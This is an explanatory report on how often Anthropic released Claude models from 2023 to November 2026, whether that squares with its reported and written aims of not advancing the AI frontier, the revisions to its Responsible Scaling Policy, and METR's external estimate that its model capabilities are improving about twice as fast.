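# How often Anthropic releases new Claude models, and its stated aim of not pushing the AI frontier

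## The release dates and the intervals between them

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company led by Dario Amodei, develops and sells Claude, a family of large language models. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic released the first Claude model in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in its most capable line, on 9 November 2026. In its early years the company said, or people understood it to say, that it did not want to speed up progress at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached so far. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Whether Anthropic's releases are consistent with these statements depends partly on how frequent they have been, and that frequency varies with how one counts them.

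### Tiers, generations and point releases

From here on, a release means the day people outside Anthropic could first use a newly named model. A release is general if any paying customer or user can use the model, and restricted if Anthropic chooses who can.

Since March 2024 Anthropic has sold Claude in tiers, which differ in size and price. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is the middle tier, and Opus was the largest until June 2026, when the company added the Mythos class above it. In that class, Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is the same underlying model for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In the autumn of 2026, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $40 from Fable 5.2 and $20 from Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and $10 from Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing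 Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Haiku 5.5 cost 50 cents for shorter requests, according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Before the tiers began with Claude 3, Anthropic offered only a main model and a faster, cheaper one, Claude Instant.

A generation is the set of models that share a whole version number, such as Claude 3 or Claude 4. A point release changes only the number after the decimal point, as Opus 4.1 did. Anthropic calls the models numbered 5.5 a new "family", but this report counts them as point releases within the fifth generation because the whole number is still 5. Once, in October 2024, Anthropic released a much improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name and number as the model it replaced.

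### The releases

From Opus 4.1 onward, the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps and its platform notes for programmers, except for Mythos Preview, which the app notes omit. Its date and all dates before Opus 4.1 come from two outside lists, systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* and Sanchez's *Timeline of Claude*, which agree wherever both give a day. Models released on the same day share a row.

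| Date | Release | Tier | Access | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | Claude 1, Claude Instant | None | Approved users | – |
| 18 Apr 2023 | Claude 1.3 | None | Approved users | 35 |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | None | General | 84 |
| 9 Aug 2023 | Claude Instant 1.2 | None | General (for programmers) | 29 |
| 21 Nov 2023 | Claude 2.1 | None | General | 104 |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | Opus, Sonnet | General | 104 |
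| 13 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Haiku | General | 9 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sonnet | General | 99 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sonnet, Haiku | General; Haiku announced only | 124 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet | General | 125 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Opus, Sonnet | General | 87 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus | General | 75 |
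| 29 Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet | General | 55 |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku | General | 16 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus | General | 40 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus | General | 73 |
| 17 Feb 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet | General | 12 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos class | Restricted | 49 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus | General | 9 |
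| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus | General | 42 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Mythos class | Fable general, Mythos restricted; both suspended 12 June, returning from 1 July | 12 |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet | General | 21 |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Opus | General | 24 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Mythos class | Fable general, Mythos restricted | 39 |
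| 22 Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus | General | 21 |
| 28 Sep 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet | General | 6 |
| 7 Oct 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Haiku | General | 9 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Mythos class | Fable general, Mythos restricted | 33 |

Sources differ by a day on the release date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to systems-analysis.ru, this is because the identifier programmers use for the model contains 20 June 2024, while Anthropic's announcement page gives 21 June. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Haiku for "later this month" (quoted in Willison 2024), so the model did not reach customers that day. Neither point changes any average below by more than a few days.

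### Three counting rules

Anthropic now takes longer to release a new generation of Claude than it did at first. The gap was 119 days between Claude 1 and Claude 2, 237 days between Claude 2 and Claude 3, 444 days between Claude 3 and Claude 4, and 383 days between Claude 4 and the fifth generation, which began with Fable 5.

This rule is the weakest of the three because Anthropic decides when to give a model a new whole number. One release date lies between Claude 1 and Claude 2, two between Claude 2 and Claude 3, four between Claude 3 and Claude 4, and nine between Claude 4 and Fable 5. The generations got longer largely because Anthropic released more models in each. If it had called Opus 5.5 "Claude 6", the latest interval would have been 105 days and the trend would have looked quite different.

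For a question about the frontier it makes more sense to follow the most capable model that anyone could buy, and to ignore cheaper models that trail behind it. Price tier is no guide here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook the larger Claude 3 Opus, and for eleven months the best Claude on sale was a Sonnet. On this rule the successive intervals run as follows:

- Claude 1 to the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to October 2024: 119, 133, 104, 108 and 124 days.
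- The upgraded 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, October 2024 to November 2025: 125, 87, 75, 55 and 56 days.
- Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, November 2025 to November 2026: 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 21 and 48 days.

The average interval fell from 118 days in 2023 and 2024 to 50 days in 2026, so the leading model on sale changed more than twice as often. Most of that fall came during 2025. The rate barely changed within 2026. Intervals that ended in the first half of the year averaged 49 days, and those that ended between July and 9 November averaged 51.

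Some of these entries are open to dispute, and with so few intervals, each one matters. The early average of 118 days leaves out Claude 1.3, which Sanchez describes as the first major upgrade. Including it lowers the average to 98. Sonnet 4.5 is also disputable, because Anthropic had presented Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as its most capable model for complex reasoning, analysis and creative work. Eight weeks later, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* described the new model, from the cheaper tier, as the best in the world at coding and using computers, and Anthropic called it "our smartest model yet" in that day's app notes. It scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, against 74.5% for Opus 4.1. This seems enough to count it. If Opus 4.1 is instead judged to have kept the lead in reasoning, the intervals of 55 and 56 days become one of 111.

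Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as level with Fable 5.1 "on most work" but also calls it "the new leading model". The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, wrote that it outperformed Fable 5.1 while costing less. If it only matched Fable 5.1 at a lower price, it was not a new leader and should be removed from the list. The average interval from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 would then rise from 50 days to 58, and the leading model would have changed less often after June 2026 than before. With or without Opus 5.5, the intervals have shortened over the long run.

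The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 beat every model the company had previously made generally available, so it belongs in the list. Its release date is less clear, because customers had it for three days before a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access. On 30 June, Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) again described Opus 4.8 as the company's most advanced widely available model. Dating Fable 5 from its return on 1 July would change the intervals before and after it from 12 and 84 days to 34 and 62. The average interval would stay the same, because it is the whole span divided by the number of intervals.

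The average interval also depends on whether restricted models count. Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which both came out after it. A list of the best Claude models available to at least some people outside Anthropic would therefore skip those two and go from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to the fifth generation. With Opus 5.5 also left out, the list has five steps in 350 days, an average of one every 70 days.

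Counting every release date gives the steepest acceleration. The dates in the table average 74 days apart from Claude 1 to the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, and 27 days apart from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as its first release since it called for slowing the frontier, and three more release dates followed within 48 days.

Much of this acceleration comes from the number of tiers. Sonnet models have come out 87 to 141 days apart since Claude 3, with no clear trend. Haiku releases are less frequent. Haiku 5.5 came out 357 days after Haiku 4.5, which Willison said "was very much showing its age". Opus had no new version for 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, but has had one about every 70 days since Opus 4. The Mythos class then added a fourth tier. On six of the 13 release dates in 2026, the most capable model on general sale did not change. Those releases were Mythos Preview, Opus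 5 and the four Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic described Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price. Releases like Opus 5 make existing capability available to more users, which may matter a good deal for competition, but they do not raise the highest level of capability.

### The press figures of September 2026

The table does not support the claim that Anthropic nearly doubled its release rate within a few months of 2026, under either of the obvious rules for counting models. Press counts that September implied such a speedup, with an average of 46 days per model in the first half of the year and 26 in the second.

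Anthropic put four new leading models on general sale in the first half of 2026 (181 days), one every 45 days, and two more in the second half by 22 September, one every 42 days. Counting every release date, the first half had seven, one every 26 days, and the second half had three by 22 September, one every 28 days. Including Sonnet 5.5, released six days later, lowers the second-half average to about 23 days. Two of these averages are very close to 46 and 26 days, but both are for the first half of the year and they count different sets of releases.

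A narrower rule, which leaves out Mythos Preview and restarts the count at Fable 5, yields both numbers. The four intervals from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 average 46 days, and the four from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 average 26. This may be how the counters worked, or it may be a coincidence. If they did use this rule, their "first half" began in November 2025, the break came on 9 June, and the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 belong to neither period. Including those 12 days in the second period would lower its average to 23 days and widen the contrast, so the choice was not obviously slanted. Still, averages like these mean little unless the reader knows which models were counted and when each period begins and ends.

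### Step size and models inside the company

Release dates don't measure how much each model improved. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored almost the same on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, 80.8% compared with 80.9%. Sonnet 5.5 came out 90 days after Sonnet 5 and scored 70.6% on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from Sonnet 5's 10.3%. Frequent releases could mean faster progress, or the same progress spread over more models.

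Anthropic's models are also in use before their public release. Selected partners were using Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got a model of that class, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the new models had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic was therefore using Fable 5.2 for some time before 9 November, but the announcement does not give the start date.

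## What Anthropic wrote and reportedly said about advancing the frontier

Critics often say that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier. The phrase can refer to at least four different promises, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- Anthropic would not publish research that makes AI systems more capable. The company wrote this in March 2023, with the qualifier "generally".
- It would not show off new capabilities early. The company put this in writing too, but only as an aim to be "thoughtful".
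- It would not launch a model better than its rivals' best. The evidence is what people remember of private conversations. Later commentary sometimes treats this as a public pledge, though the critics who looked for one in 2024 did not find it.
- It would not make its models more powerful faster than its safeguards allowed. Anthropic published this as a formal commitment in September 2023 and loosened it in February 2026.

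Only the promise about launches would have directly restricted the releases listed above, and it is the one with the weakest documentation.

### The March 2023 essay

The written record starts with *Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, six days before it opened Claude to approved users. In it, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

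The sentence is about publication, and it gives Anthropic's wish not to advance the frontier as the reason for keeping research private. A strong product can also spur rivals to move faster, and some critics later read the sentence as a promise about launches. One defender of the company answered that it was an offhand line in a blog post, and that a wish is only one consideration among others. That seems right but incomplete. Anthropic promised nothing about launches in this sentence, although it is fair to ask why a reason for keeping research private should not also apply to products.

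In the essay, Anthropic also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities "even without publication". It gave the example of Claude, whose first version it trained in the spring of 2022 and chose to use for safety research instead of releasing. Anthropic said it had since started to release Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had shrunk.

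So Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year. The wording implies that the model was ahead of anything the public could use in 2022, and that Anthropic waited until other companies had partly caught up. This is the best-documented case of the company delaying a launch to avoid advancing the public frontier. But Anthropic described a single decision, and did not say how large the gap had been or that it would treat the next model the same way.

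In much of the essay, Anthropic argues for staying close to the frontier. It expected some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human level, and it thought that some safety methods worked only on large models. Paying to use another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and look inside it. Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off, since safety research should not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". These reasons support building and studying powerful models more than selling them, though Anthropic also wanted experience of putting safety research into real systems.

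Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the AI transition to take centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It also announced that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. So when it published the sentence about not advancing capabilities, it was already preparing the rule it later adopted.

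### The launch of Claude 3

Anthropic described its work very differently a year later, when it announced on 4 March 2024 that the Claude 3 family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that Opus was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". In 2023 the company had mostly argued that safety research needed frontier models, but now it wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. It added that "we plan to release frequent updates to the Claude 3 model family". The first of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arrived after about the usual interval.

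These passages set off an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the post *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4* (2024). One critic posed a dilemma. Either Claude 3 did not outperform its peers, in which case the announcement was misleading, or it did, and then Anthropic had misled the people whom it had led to expect otherwise. (Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's newer version scored higher on the tests for which both had results.)

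The same critic conceded that Anthropic had never, as far as they knew, publicly said that it would not push the frontier, but thought it had implied this, partly in two podcast interviews with Amodei. In one of them, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Amodei said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead", building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, or stirring up excitement about the latest advances. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily conclude that Anthropic meant to stay a little behind. Another participant thought that the actual statements had been closer to "stay on the frontier", and that a broader impression had grown up around them.

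### What Moskovitz and Gwern reported

The more specific claim comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that Amodei had left him believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post is no longer online, but other people quoted the phrase. It is unclear when the conversation took place. A participant in a thread about it asked whether it was before or after Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and nobody there answered.

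In *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described discussing scaling with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Gwern came away with the impression that Anthropic would spend heavily on models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research, but "would only release access to second-best models". As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to go first and then catch up, to avoid either feeding a race or becoming irrelevant.

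This fits Anthropic's behavior in October 2022, when it had trained a version of Claude but not released it. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fit as well, because Claude 2 could handle unusually long texts but was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

The two accounts differ slightly. In Gwern's version, Anthropic could not release the best model on the market, however small its lead. Moskovitz's version includes the word "meaningfully", so it might allow a model slightly better than GPT-4. Several people who tried Opus in its first days judged it to be slightly better. If they were right, Anthropic broke the rule as Gwern remembered it, but perhaps not as Moskovitz did.

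Nobody has produced a recording or a written promise, and Gwern was recalling a conversation from about sixteen months before. Still, an investor and an independent writer came away with similar beliefs, and a third person in the thread had heard people working at or close to Anthropic say similar things, though he or she hadn't asked for specifics. Amodei probably did describe something like this in 2022. It is much harder to tell whether he presented it as a lasting commitment or as the current plan.

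### Replies and the rejoinder

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, remembered it differently. When he tried to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refrain from advancing the state of the art. He described a "more amorphous" strategy in which Anthropic would "think carefully about when to do releases" and advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He later called the episode an honest miscommunication that had been exaggerated as people repeated it. Other employees reportedly described not advancing the frontier as a priority the company had held for a time rather than a policy.

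These recollections are surprisingly compatible with Gwern's. If Amodei explained in 2022 how Anthropic was timing its releases, one listener could have understood it as a plan and another as a promise, and both could report the conversation honestly. An investor deciding whether to put money in would still have good reason to care whether it was a promise.

Some defenders of the launch justified it by its effects. One argued that Claude 3 might slow OpenAI down by giving it more competition. The defender reasoned that a company with a monopoly on the clearly best model can charge high prices and attract enormous investment. If several companies have comparable models, investors cannot tell who will win, so they divide their money, and the prospect of continued competition lowers the profits each company can expect.

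The argument works only if Anthropic draws money away from OpenAI. A critic in the thread doubted that OpenAI had found it harder to raise money, and the participant who had spoken of diverting money agreed that most of Anthropic's investment would not otherwise have gone to OpenAI. It might have gone to less careful start-ups or stayed inside Google. Competition for customers can also speed up development. One commenter, who expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, imagined an internal OpenAI email telling staff to move faster with their best models before too many other users switched.

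Others argued that Claude 3 had not reached the frontier, because it only matched what OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were confident that OpenAI had kept scaling and would soon release something stronger. They counted a company's unreleased models as part of the frontier, so Anthropic could sell the best model available and still be behind. This argument relies on a guess about OpenAI's unreleased work. It also fits poorly with the worry about racing, since rivals lose customers to models that people can buy.

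Anthropic had apparently told investors something more ambitious. Its leaked pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Gwern saw no contradiction, arguing that a company can keep its best model to itself and still be so strong that newcomers give up. Anthropic and one other company might then share the market, each holding improvements in reserve. The critic found it hard to believe that a company would raise billions of dollars while promising never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

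These replies do not quite answer the complaint, which was about the impression Anthropic had given. The critics thought Anthropic had gained money and staff from people who believed it would not race, must have known what they believed, and did not correct them. Even a participant who thought the launch was compatible with staying behind the frontier agreed that Anthropic had benefited from this belief among effective altruists, whose movement has long supported AI safety work. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic benefited, but the claim that it was vague on purpose is conjecture, as the critic who made it partly admitted. That critic also asked Anthropic to say explicitly whether it intended to push the frontier. Some time later, a person who had defended the launch was disappointed that Anthropic had still not clarified its position.

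### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Hubinger said Anthropic's actual commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which the company would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The critics replied that if the policy replaced an earlier practice of holding back, Anthropic should have said so, because people who believed in that practice could read the whole policy without noticing any change.

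The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at the second level, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model at the third level would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic listed security measures it had to have in place before training such a model, and further safeguards it needed before anyone used it.

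Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It set the tests to trigger early as a safety margin. If a model triggered them before the safeguards were ready, training would stop. More generally, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

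This promise did not depend on what rivals did. Even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But the policy did not require Anthropic to stay behind its rivals. A company with adequate safeguards could have followed it while releasing the world's best models as often as it liked. The policy's stated goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe.

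The core promise stayed in place for two and a half years. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One smaller change came in October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed evaluations. Over the following year, the time between its leading models fell from about four months to two. The fourfold-compute trigger remained, but the calendar rule now allowed several releases between rounds of comprehensive tests.

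Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the promise. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it planned to do in any case from what it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote that "we cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

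An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. One scenario is that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In this scenario, Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In another scenario, where there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

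The condition about a lead somewhat resembles the practice that Gwern described, because in both cases being ahead is a reason to wait. But the reported practice was meant to avoid provoking a race, so Anthropic would have waited even with a perfectly safe model. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead as soon as it has a convincing safety argument or loses its lead. Neither scenario applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to release is likely to be greatest.

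In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, not only in these cases, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the condition about a significant lead and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Being free to pause, or willing to consider it, is much weaker than the 2023 commitment.

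The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) revived the 2024 complaint about impressions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee who had pushed for the change had already addressed this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that it had been easy to see the RSP as a binding promise to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". This admission carries some weight because it came from inside the company. The warning is harder to find in the 2023 version, where the emergency exception is much narrower and Anthropic expected most updates to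 be incremental.

Neither version limits how often Anthropic may release a model. The intervals in the 2023 policy govern testing. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report, which assesses the overall dangers from the company's models, every three to six months, and Anthropic notes that these reports "will not be published with each new model release". If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, the company must publish a discussion of what that changes. Anthropic released models on eleven dates between 24 February and 9 November 2026, and that number alone breaks no rule in the policy. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's roadmap of 19 October separates the speed of research from safeguards for individual models, and Anthropic plans to produce a framework for the speed of research by mid-January.

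## Measurements of how fast the models improved

Release dates alone don't show whether Anthropic sped up AI, because a company can deliver the same amount of improvement in a year through two releases or eight. The answer also depends on whether Claude models improved faster as releases became more frequent, and whether they were better than all other publicly available models when they came out.

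Analysts often plot only the models that set a new record on their release date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, pointed out that more frequent releases can make progress look faster in such a plot. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore also draws lines between successive records and uses them to estimate a value for every day.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

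The most detailed outside evidence of how fast Anthropic's models improved is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its team, equal to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

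METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark rarely works for several years of models, because early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and recent ones answer nearly every question on an easy test. An index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

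σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers, which makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests. Epoch AI then fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A point on such a scale has no natural meaning, so the useful quantity is the ratio between the growth rates of two periods.

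METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

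Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR was unsure how far it carries over to real work, much of which is messier.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, which makes the case for a doubling hard to assess. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This closely resembles the reason it gave in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research, although a company without that concern would also keep its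 methods from competitors. METR's conclusion doesn't rest on AECI alone, so flaws in the index would not necessarily overturn it, but the public has to trust METR about the other evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold in the public version of the August report, but was less certain in a private version. The private version gave a central estimate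 just below two, and said that the true figure was more likely lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording mattered because it turned an estimate that could fall on either side of 2 into a statement that Anthropic was below it. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

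### A steady doubling or a jump

Other people have interpreted the published scores as something other than a clean doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues against the reading that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. He accepts that the public models alone could support it, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out because they keep rising steeply after the jump. Adding the latest of those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

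A jump combined with faster growth is harder to rule out. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the scores quite well. dprkay guessed that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast as before, but that the rate for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the earlier one. Anthropic's own numbers suggest some kind of jump. It placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through its earlier leading models. That line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only about one point above the same line.

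These slopes also give a rough estimate of how much each release improved on the last. On dprkay's reading of the chart, scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 a year before that. Leading models came out an average of 118 days apart in 2023 and 2024, about 80 during most of 2025 and 50 in 2026, so the average gain per release was about 5 points in the first period, 3 in the second and 4 in the third. In 2025 Anthropic seems to have made smaller, more frequent releases while progress continued at much the same rate. In 2026 the gain per release grew even though releases came more often, which is hard to explain unless the models really were improving faster.

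It is less clear whether Anthropic was also speeding up the industry. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration across all developers by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three of the measures had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's result has much the same limitation.

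Epoch AI dated the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, more than a year before the break METR found in the Claude data. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, reconciled the two dates in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. By this account, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but nearly all of that came from OpenAI. Claude models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist questioned whether coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, since OpenAI's was very similar and came when agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning (the training by reward that produced reasoning models) a year later than OpenAI did.

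This bears on Anthropic's aim of not pushing the frontier. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic spent 2026 catching up with a frontier that was already moving quickly and then took the lead, but did not double the frontier's speed a second time. By the same account, though, Anthropic is now moving somewhat faster than OpenAI. If Anthropic is both ahead and faster, it is advancing the frontier, whatever originally caused its speed.

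### Whether Claude led at launch

METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. It puts Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, at about four minutes, the same as the original GPT-4 from a year earlier and OpenAI's November 2023 update. The measure is coarse for such short tasks, and some early users preferred Opus, but the estimate doesn't support Anthropic's claim at launch that Opus was leading the frontier.

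The size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead, if it had one, is harder to establish. The model came out in June 2024, shortly before OpenAI, by nostalgebraist's account, overtook its rivals with reasoning models. Any general lead was therefore brief, probably lasting months.

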